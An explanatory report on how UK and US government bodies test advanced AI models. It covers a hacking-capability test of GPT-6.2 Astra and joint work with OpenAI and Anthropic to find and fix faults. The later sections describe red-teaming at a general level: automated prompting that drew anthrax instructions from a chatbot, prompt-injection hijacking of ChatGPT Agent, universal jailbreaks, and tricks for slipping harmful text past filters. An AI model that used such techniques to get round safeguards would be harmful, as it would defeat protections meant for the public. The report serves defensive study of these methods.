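# Government testing of AI models and how developers fix what it finds

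## The public bodies that test AI models and how a test is arranged

Several governments run public bodies that test advanced AI models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These bodies examine what a model can do, how it behaves, and how easily someone could misuse it. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation founded in November 2023, and a much smaller centre at the US Commerce Department, which has had three names and is called "the US centre" here. The European Union's AI Office does related work backed by law. In Britain and America, testing is mostly voluntary. A company provides its model, the testers tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to do about it.

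### Why governments began to test

Until 2023, the companies that built the most advanced AI models did most of the testing themselves. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains that companies' safety research followed no common standard and that nobody outside could verify the results. Even companies acting in good faith could not do some of the tests. To judge whether a model would really help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know a fair amount about how people make these weapons and who is trying to, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret.

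The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak, who argues that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework," recalled the three men admitting that the pace of development surprised even them. So some of the push for outside testing came from the developers whose models the government would test.

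The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the whole department had one AI researcher when he arrived that June. In November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute and hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, eleven countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to work together on safety evaluations. British testers first gained access to unreleased models through that agreement, which had no legal force.

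### Names, staff and money

The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and now lists over 100 technical staff. It tested 16 models in its first twelve months (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*) and had tested more than 30 in total by December 2025 (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its remit narrowed. Its priorities in 2023 included biased outputs and discrimination. Its website now lists research areas including cyber attacks, safeguards, human oversight and political persuasion, but not bias.

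The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year. The New York Times gives a figure of £360 million, which is presumably a total over several years, but doesn't say what period this covers. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British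 budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Most of the companies whose models it tests are American, so the better-funded British institute is further from the developers. The American center has also lost its permanent director and stopped publishing its reports on how models perform.

The two bodies have different purposes as well as different budgets. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current statement of its remit, lists tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers alongside assessments of "adversary" systems and of international competition. The centre is also supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. UK AISI describes its job as informing governments about risk.

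According to The New York Times, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes. Ten governments belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China and India are not members. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute and the American centre also dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025.

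Members use the network to compare methods, but it has no power over them or over developers. Its first guidance document, published around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, sets out common practice for automated tests, in which software (often another AI model) does the marking. These tests are the easiest part of the work to standardise. The document does not cover deliberate attacks on safeguards, tests of how models behave, or experiments with human participants.

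### Three kinds of test

A **capability test** measures what a model can do when testers try to get the best performance from it. In an early British example, the AI Safety Institute (2024) gave a series of models 101 questions on microbiology and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such scores are evidence of what the models know, but it is harder to test how much that knowledge would help someone working in a laboratory.

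A **behaviour test** measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The network calls this a "propensity evaluation", and NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance from Seoul, defines it as measuring how likely a model is to respond in certain ways. In another of its early tests, the British institute asked a model for career advice on behalf of invented teenagers, without telling it to take class into account. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the same teenager had less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and the model usually recommended becoming a historian.

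A **safeguard test** measures how well a model's protections withstand attacks. Testers call these attacks "red-teaming". The protections include refusals trained into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. In May 2026, a New York Times reporter watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused. The experts then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a method.

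Testers ask for the same model in two forms, one with its safeguards and one without, so that they can test what the model can do separately from how well its safeguards work. A chatbot that refuses to answer a question about anthrax has done well on a safeguard test, but the tester still doesn't know whether it could have answered correctly. A model with dangerous capabilities may be reasonably safe to sell if its safeguards are strong.

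### Before release and after

A pre-deployment test takes place before the public can use a model. Its advantage is that the developer can still change the model or hold it back before anyone is harmed. The drawback is that testers have limited time, because they must fit their work in before a release date chosen for commercial reasons. They may also be testing an earlier version of the model than the one customers get. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, the AI Security Institute considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models because they are available sooner, but acknowledged that nobody had worked out how similar a proxy must be to the released model.

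Once a model is deployed, anyone can test it through an ordinary account or, for an open-weight model, by downloading its trained parameters. A model that did well before release may need testing again after the developer connects it to web search or other software, lets it read longer documents, or allows customers to train it further. People outside the company may also publish a new way around the safeguards or a better framework for running the model as an agent (a system that takes actions by itself over many steps). Even if the model's parameters have not changed, the earlier result may no longer reflect what a user can get from it.

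### One assessment, step by step

The fullest public account of how an assessment runs comes from Britain and dates mostly from 2024. Some details will have changed since then, but the order of the steps has probably changed less, because it follows from the nature of the task.

UK AISI cannot test every model, so it chooses those likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It estimates this in advance from the computing power used in training. It also considers how many people will be able to use the model. The institute has admitted that these measures are rough proxies and could miss a dangerous system, such as a small, specialised one.

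No British law requires developers to take part in testing. By the end of 2025, the UK government had signed memoranda of understanding with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and each included a commitment to work with the institute. The government added a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Unreleased models are commercial secrets, so the testers give each company and each exercise a code name and let only people on a named list see the material.

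*Getting access.* What a company supplies limits what a test can show. The AI Security Institute asked for the version the public will use and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse. It also asked to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, talk with the company's engineers and see their internal results. It wanted the company to promise not to log the test questions, because a developer who keeps them can learn what the testers look for, and a later model may score well simply because the questions were in its training data. These requests describe what good testing needs, and companies do not always meet all of them. As of May 2026, the institute's researchers received no information about how the top models are trained.

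Testers design a test around a specific route to harm. If they are worried about inexperienced attackers, the prompts should sound like a novice wrote them, and may even come from recordings of real novices. Before the model arrives, the testers settle as much as they can, including the tasks, the scoring and the comparisons, and even draft the report with the results left blank. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves days when a release is close and makes it harder to decide after seeing the results what would have counted as worrying. The testers leave the exact prompts open because different models respond to different ones.

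*Running it.* In the scheme the institute was piloting in 2024, cheap tests came first and decided whether expensive ones followed.

| Tier | What the testers do | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks across many areas | A few days (one to two weeks with checks and reporting) |
| Standard | Manual work to bring out the model's best performance, new attacks, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
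| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

The first tier is the weak point, because nobody orders the deeper tests if the automated ones miss something. The institute said that how often this happens is an open question.

At every tier, testers spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as a determined user could make it perform. They rewrite prompts, give the model tools, let it try repeatedly, or train it on similar problems. If they do too little of this, the score is too low. The score can also be too high if they tune their methods on the test questions, so they keep separate sets of questions for tuning and testing.

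The human studies in the top tier measure "uplift" by comparing a group that attempts a task with the AI model to a group that has only a search engine or other existing tools. These studies come closest to answering the question governments care about, but they are slow and costly, and the tasks have to be harmless stand-ins for the real thing. The method is also still unsettled, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on draft guidance for such studies, appeared only in late November.

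Some tasks can be marked automatically as a pass or fail. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model passes if it breaks into a computer system and finds a hidden piece of text. Written answers are harder to grade. Experts draw up a marking scheme, a second AI model applies it to thousands of answers, and people mark a sample by hand to see whether they agree with the second model's marks. NAAIMES treats this human check as one of the most important steps in moving to automatic grading. A raw score also needs a comparison, such as the results of human experts, novices or earlier models, because ten per cent could be a weak or an alarming result depending on the task.

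*Reporting to the developer.* UK AISI reports its findings privately to the company. It does not guarantee that they are accurate and takes no responsibility for the decision to release the model. It also withholds some of its methods so that a company cannot simply prepare for the next test.

After a test, the company decides what to change, if anything. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told The New York Times that developers "try to fix it, report something back to us". Beaumont, then the institute's director, wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. Full remediation includes attacking the repaired system again to see whether the fix holds, but a voluntary agreement doesn't guarantee a retest.

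The institute publishes a selection of its results, sometimes quickly. It published its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had kept from the public because of its hacking ability, six days after Anthropic announced the model. Other results reasonably stay private because they contain company secrets or would amount to instructions for an attacker. As a result, outsiders cannot work out how many private reports led to a change, or how many a company read but did not act on.

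### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which date from August 2024 according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements brought the total to five developers, including most of the leading American ones but not Meta.

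NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms of the agreements, which allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which capability tests need. Staff from other parts of government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret knowledge about weapons or hostile states without passing it to the company. But the centre's own remit is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, so the classified work presumably relies heavily on the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

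By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a respectable number for a body with $10 million a year, but it is hard to draw conclusions from. The total seems to include assessments made after release as well as before, and NIST did not list the models, report any findings or describe what any developer changed. The announcement is good evidence that the companies were giving the government real access in the spring of 2026, but it addresses whether the products improved only by describing the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements".

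### Testing, advising and regulating

Testing, advising and regulating are different jobs, though public discussion often mixes them up. A tester finds out what a model does. An adviser tells a minister or a company how to interpret the findings. A regulator can require a test, a repair, a delay or a withdrawal. One agency may do all three. The US road safety regulator, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets the standards that manufacturers must meet. UK AISI and the US centre test and advise, but neither can order a developer to fix a fault.

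Both governments deliberately chose not to make their institutes regulators. The British founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", that it will not label any system safe, and that it is not responsible for release decisions. Lutnick said of the American version in 2025, "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The choice has some merit. Engineers may speak more freely to a tester who cannot punish their employer, and in 2023 the science was too immature to support a pass mark. A year into the work, the AI Security Institute's testers still considered the field too young to certify a system as safe.

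Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. They also write that its way of working, built on seeing the most advanced models before release, has been under threat. In November 2024 the institute's leaders were expecting a law that would put it on a statutory footing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap. The committee rightly listed a "power to stop" separately, because a law that guaranteed access would prevent companies from refusing tests but would not give UK AISI powers beyond testing.

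In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, as reported in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that the developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain might lose access to their technology if it legislated alone. That is a serious worry for a country that imports nearly all of its most advanced AI. But this dependence also weakens the voluntary system, because foreign developers can refuse to give Britain's testers access to a model.

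## A capability test: GPT-6.2 Astra on Britain's hardest simulated network

In November 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, let UK AISI test an unreleased version of its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the protections against hacking requests switched off. The institute told the model to take control of the research division's computers in a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the model succeeded in all 12 runs. Zero Energy is the hardest such network the institute has used, according to its 1 December announcement, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

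### The network

Security researchers call a simulated network of this kind a cyber range. A model has to work through it alone over many steps and recover when something fails. UK AISI used to rely more on "capture the flag" puzzles, which pose one problem at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says the institute moved on because the puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and mostly left out the monitoring that real defenders do.

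The institute's earlier ranges each contained a weak route that the designers had planted. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small and poorly defended network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Zero Energy has no planted route. According to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tests whether a model can find a way into a network after experts have reviewed its security. This makes the test more realistic, but it also makes a failure harder to interpret, because until a model got in, nobody could be sure that a route existed.

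Zorz (2026) describes the range's design in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence body, helped review it. The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, administrators have a dedicated machine, and software looks for malicious activity on each computer. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. Their goal was to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows systems, and they received no advice on how to do it.

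### Runs, time and cost

UK AISI tested three OpenAI models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the typical time and cost of a successful run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
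| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated technical fault cut it short.

The "five hours" in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took three times as long. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months the institute spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, that compares the time it takes to build a test with the time it takes to pass it. The time skilled human attackers need on the same network would be a more useful comparison.

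Both Astra models went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses about how the defences worked, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its ranges before. It matters more than the speed because a model that can only repeat published attacks is less of a threat to a company that has already defended against them.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety report on the model on the 17th. Twelve 15-hour runs would take more than a week one after another, so the testers must have run several at once. Automated ranges make this possible, which helps when a release is close.

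### Conditions that raise or lower the result

*Safeguards were off*, so the result overstates what a member of the public could do with the model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its protections, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and a determined person can try again, but a 15-hour attack gives the filters and account monitoring many chances to stop it. The result is a better guide to what OpenAI's approved security customers could do, since they get a version that refuses less. Open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, trail the best closed models by only months.

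*No security team was defending the network.* Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI was there to notice an intruder and respond. This also makes the result too high. A median run of 15.4 hours would give a competent team plenty of time to spot something odd, though many companies have no such team, and an attacker can start on a Friday night, when fewer staff are likely to be working. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside company Irregular, gives some idea of how much defenders might matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, a skill an attacker would need against a watchful defender. That was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

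*A setup error made the start of the test easier.* The testers meant the models to break in from outside, but a wrongly configured router let them reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker already inside the network. The result therefore overstates how well they can break in, though on this point it is about right as a guide to what they can do afterwards. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

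Several smaller conditions also affect how the result carries over to real companies, and some of them pull the other way.

| Condition | Effect on the result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some Windows protections for login secrets were off because they clashed with the simulation | Too high | Companies that use them are harder to attack |
| The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Too high for well-run networks | Many real companies are slow to update, so it is realistic for them |
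| The task ended at administrator control | Too high as a guide to damage | A real attacker must also steal data, stay hidden or disrupt something |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear | There were fewer ways in, but also less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Probably too low | A real attacker can look things up and fetch tools |
| No human helped | Too low | An expert could redirect a model that was stuck |

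Nobody can combine these effects into one corrected figure, because the institute did not measure them separately. The first three conditions probably have the largest effects, and all three make the result overstate an ordinary user's chances against a well-defended company. The test is much stronger evidence about an attacker already inside an unmonitored network.

The conditions also affect how OpenAI should classify the model. OpenAI's top risk level for hacking, "Critical", applies to models that meet either of two descriptions. The first is a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is a model that, given only a general goal, can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and UK AISI said its result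 supported the rating, particularly under the second description.

Whether it does depends on what "hardened" means. Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets", yet the same model beat Zero Energy in every run it finished. Irregular may have given the model less time, or its targets may have been tougher than a network with some protections disabled and a faulty router. The British result supports the rating well, but a repeat without the router fault would be better evidence.

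OpenAI could only restrict who uses this ability and how. It could not simply repair it like a bug, because the same skill helps defenders find flaws in their own systems. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for people who want fuller access. OpenAI's own evaluations had already raised the possibility of a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, so it is hard to tell how much the British test contributed to these measures. The NCSC also responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

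### Why the result is a lower bound

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If the model completes a task, it can do that task, but a failure shows only that it didn't complete the task with the instructions, tools and time it was given.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the institute noted that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger allowance of text to work through, or different prompting. Even for the models that succeeded, better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human partner could improve the result. A company that treats a failed test as proof of safety is assuming that no outsider will ever try harder than the testers did. That assumption is unlikely to hold for a model with millions of users, some of whom will spend months on it.

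UK AISI describes its result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the task the models did, but the result does not establish a minimum for harder tasks. The router fault made part of the intended test easier, so the 12 successes do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into this network from outside. It may well be able to, but nobody has shown it yet. The successes also do not show whether the model would attack a network without being told to. Behaviour tests, such as the one UK AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra, address that question.

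### A test solved at its first use

The institute had meant Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time. Constantin reports that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

A test that a model always passes can no longer measure progress, because a model twice as capable would also score 12 out of 12. Time and cost still separate GPT-6.2 Astra from its predecessor, but they are less direct measures, because a model can be quicker without being able to do anything new. The institute also has no intermediate scores, since one model failed every time and the next two never failed. It therefore cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra barely passed or could have passed a much harder test. It describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much.

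The older ranges were more informative for a while, because scores in the middle of the scale left room for the next model to do visibly better or worse. In UK AISI's tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

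The usual remedy is a harder test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, points out that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The perfect score had hidden how much the model still could not do. Part of the gap may also come from the model having met the older flaws in its training data, which is another reason to keep replacing the questions. Questions are fairly easy to replace, but building a new network on the scale of Zero Energy takes months, and new models currently arrive faster than that.

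### How much 12 runs can show

A model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 could still have a true success rate below 100%. The rate might be 90%, for example, and the model a little lucky. Statisticians account for this by estimating the lowest true rate at which a perfect score would still be plausible.

If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹². That chance is 1 in 4,096 if the true rate is 50%, and 28% if it is 90%, so the result doesn't rule out a rate of 90%. The usual two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its lower limit is the rate at which *p*¹² equals 0.025, which is about 74%. The data are therefore compatible with any success rate from about 74% to 100% on this network.

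For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the lower limit is about 72%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would reduce it to about 62%, so testers should decide in advance how to count interrupted runs. The two Mythos scores are even less precise. Three successes in 10 are compatible with true rates from 7% to 65%, and six in 10 with rates from 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large could appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version probably was better, given that it also completed a range that no model had completed before, but the 10 attempts on The Last Ones are weak evidence of that.

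For a dangerous capability, this imprecision doesn't matter much. The warning to defenders is the same whether the true rate is 74% or 99%, because even an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

It matters far more when testers look for a rare fault and don't find one. If *p* is now the failure rate, the chance that a safeguard holds in all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The whole 5% is on one side because only the upper limit matters.) The failure rate could still be nearly 25% after 12 clean tests, and 1% after 300.

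If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, the chance that 300 tests all miss it is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%. If people use the product a million times a day, the same fault appears about 100 times a day. Testers can therefore do nothing wrong and still miss a fault that the public finds on the first day. They would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but at $168 a run, running a test like Zero Energy 30,000 times would cost about $5 million.

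All these figures are a guide to real use only if the test resembles it. The 12 runs provide 12 data points on how often GPT-6.2 Astra beats Zero Energy, but because they all used the same range, they provide only one on how many of the world's well-defended networks it could beat. Another hundred runs on that range would make the estimate for Zero Energy more precise but would barely improve the estimate for other networks.

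### Languages, graders and settings

More runs also cannot correct for testers' choices, such as the language of the questions or the rule for marking an answer. The international network of government testing bodies has run joint exercises to study these choices, treating the models' scores as secondary.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise, led by Singapore, in which the members tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Another AI model graded the answers, people checked them, and the human verdict prevailed where the two disagreed. Safeguards in other languages were generally somewhat weaker than in English,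 but within about 10–15% of the English results. This weakness appeared in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in languages with little training data, such as Kiswahili. A developer that tests only in English will therefore tend to overestimate its safeguards in other languages, though not hugely.

The reported results come from a single run in each language, and most kinds of harm had only 100 prompts. A score of 80 out of 100 has a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%, so a ten-point gap between two languages on one kind of harm could easily be due to chance. A gap of that size across all 699 prompts would almost certainly be real. The testers did repeat the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and judged the results consistent enough to proceed.

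English names left in translated prompts mixed the languages, which made the safety test less effective. Vij and colleagues concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each culture rather than translate them literally. The answers were also hard to grade. In Cantonese, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid refusing directly, which would be impolite. A grader that looks for a blunt "no" could get both kinds of answer wrong. The AI grader was useful for a first pass, but people still had to grade the subtler cases.

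*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise, in which the members tested agents that use software tools on 158 tasks in nine languages. The tasks covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and whether an agent should refuse depended on the task. An agent passed if it refused to find someone a fake passport, but failed if it refused an innocent errand because a file contained a malicious instruction. To pass, it had to ignore every part of that instruction. If every refusal had counted as safe, an agent that refused everything would have got a perfect score.

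Testers also had to choose how to calculate the pass rate. In that exercise, they divided the number of passes by the total number of tasks, including those where a technical failure made it impossible to judge the agent's behaviour. If an agent passes 60 tasks, fails 30 and breaks down on 10, its pass rate is 60% by this rule, but 67% if the testers leave out the breakdowns. Both figures are correct, but it would be wrong to compare pass rates calculated by different rules.

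The exercise used two AI graders, one of which officially supported only English, and measured how often each disagreed with human markers. The markers could see the AI graders' verdicts while they worked, which saves time but may have drawn them towards the same answers and made the graders look more reliable than they were. The measure also counted some disagreements as agreement. If a person thought an agent had carried out part of a fraud and the AI grader thought it had carried out all of it, the two were recorded as agreeing because both verdicts counted as a fail.

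Singapore and South Korea followed up one finding from the agent exercise, that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers their institutes' tests of 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee. Each institute developed its own scenarios, tools, agent software and scoring criteria, and the paper reports both sets of results. This takes more work than sharing a single test, but if the same agent does well on one version and badly on the other, the testers know that its score depends partly on how they built the test.

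## Finding and fixing faults in ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Claude

A developer can try to close a hole in a product's security or safeguards, which sets such holes apart from a model's hacking ability. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic let UK AISI and the US centre look for these holes under their voluntary agreements, then worked with the testers to fix them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September, describe the work. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but these are still the fullest public accounts of government testers and developers fixing faults together.

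### A way to take over ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and use websites where its user had logged in. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or agent hijacking when the attacker gains control of what the agent does.

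OpenAI knew about the danger before the release. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report that came with the product, lists several defences, including filters, limits on network access and requests for the user's confirmation. Several cybersecurity organisations had also attacked the agent with prompt injections. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the model without its surrounding filters resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch private information and send it to an attacker. That result explains why OpenAI wanted more testing.

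The US centre received early access, which helped its team understand how the system worked, and then attacked the released version. The team found two new flaws of the kind found in ordinary software. At first it thought other protections in OpenAI's design would stop attackers from using them, but it then found that an attacker could get past those protections by hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session, and pose as the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

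The centre's team included specialists in both conventional security, who might have dismissed these flaws as harmless if working alone, and AI, who might never have looked for them. OpenAI writes that the attack required a sophisticated attacker and "certain circumstances", but does not describe the circumstances, so outsiders cannot estimate how many users were at risk.

The centre reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Running ChatGPT on its own servers helped, because OpenAI could repair it for every user without anyone having to install an update. But the repair did not make the agent immune to hijacking. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*.

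### Four months of attacks on OpenAI's biology safeguards

UK AISI's work with OpenAI was slower and less orderly. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards that work for many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of questions, so an attacker would need a method that keeps working.

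OpenAI combined trained refusals and account monitoring with a two-stage filter. A fast first stage picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a slower AI monitor, which blocked dangerous answers. On deliberately difficult tests of ChatGPT Agent, the model answered safely 88% of the time, and the monitor caught 84% of the content it should have. Multiplying the two failure rates makes the system look safer than it is, because a universal jailbreak is designed to beat all the layers at once. The resulting estimate, that only about 2% of dangerous answers would get past both the model and the monitor, holds only if the two fail independently.

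The testers started with an older model, o3, and an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would give UK AISI the updated system for further testing.

They then found more ways around the safeguards on GPT-5. Several jailbreaks got past the model's trained refusals without making its answers worse, although the monitor still flagged them. One attack got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published its GPT-5 safety report. The company argued that anyone developing this attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account.

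In all, UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports to OpenAI, and the two teams met about once a week. Some of the faults were in how OpenAI had configured the product, not in the model, and they let harmful text in or out without moderation. Testers who attack only the model would miss these faults, so testing the whole product is important.

OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This is a real improvement against a lone attacker with one account, but it is less reassuring against someone who uses many accounts, a tactic that OpenAI lists in its own threat analysis. An attacker can also pass a finished jailbreak to people who have set off no warnings. OpenAI monitors social media for jailbreaks and runs a bounty programme for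 people who report them, which should help but cannot catch jailbreaks shared privately.

### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic gave both government bodies several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the AI filters that detect and block jailbreaks of its Claude models. The two bodies tested the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before and after release.

The testers found that adding certain false notes to a conversation could make the early filters miss harmful content entirely. They also got harmful text past the filters by disguising it or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic changed the basic design of its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. The testers also built an automated system that gradually turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

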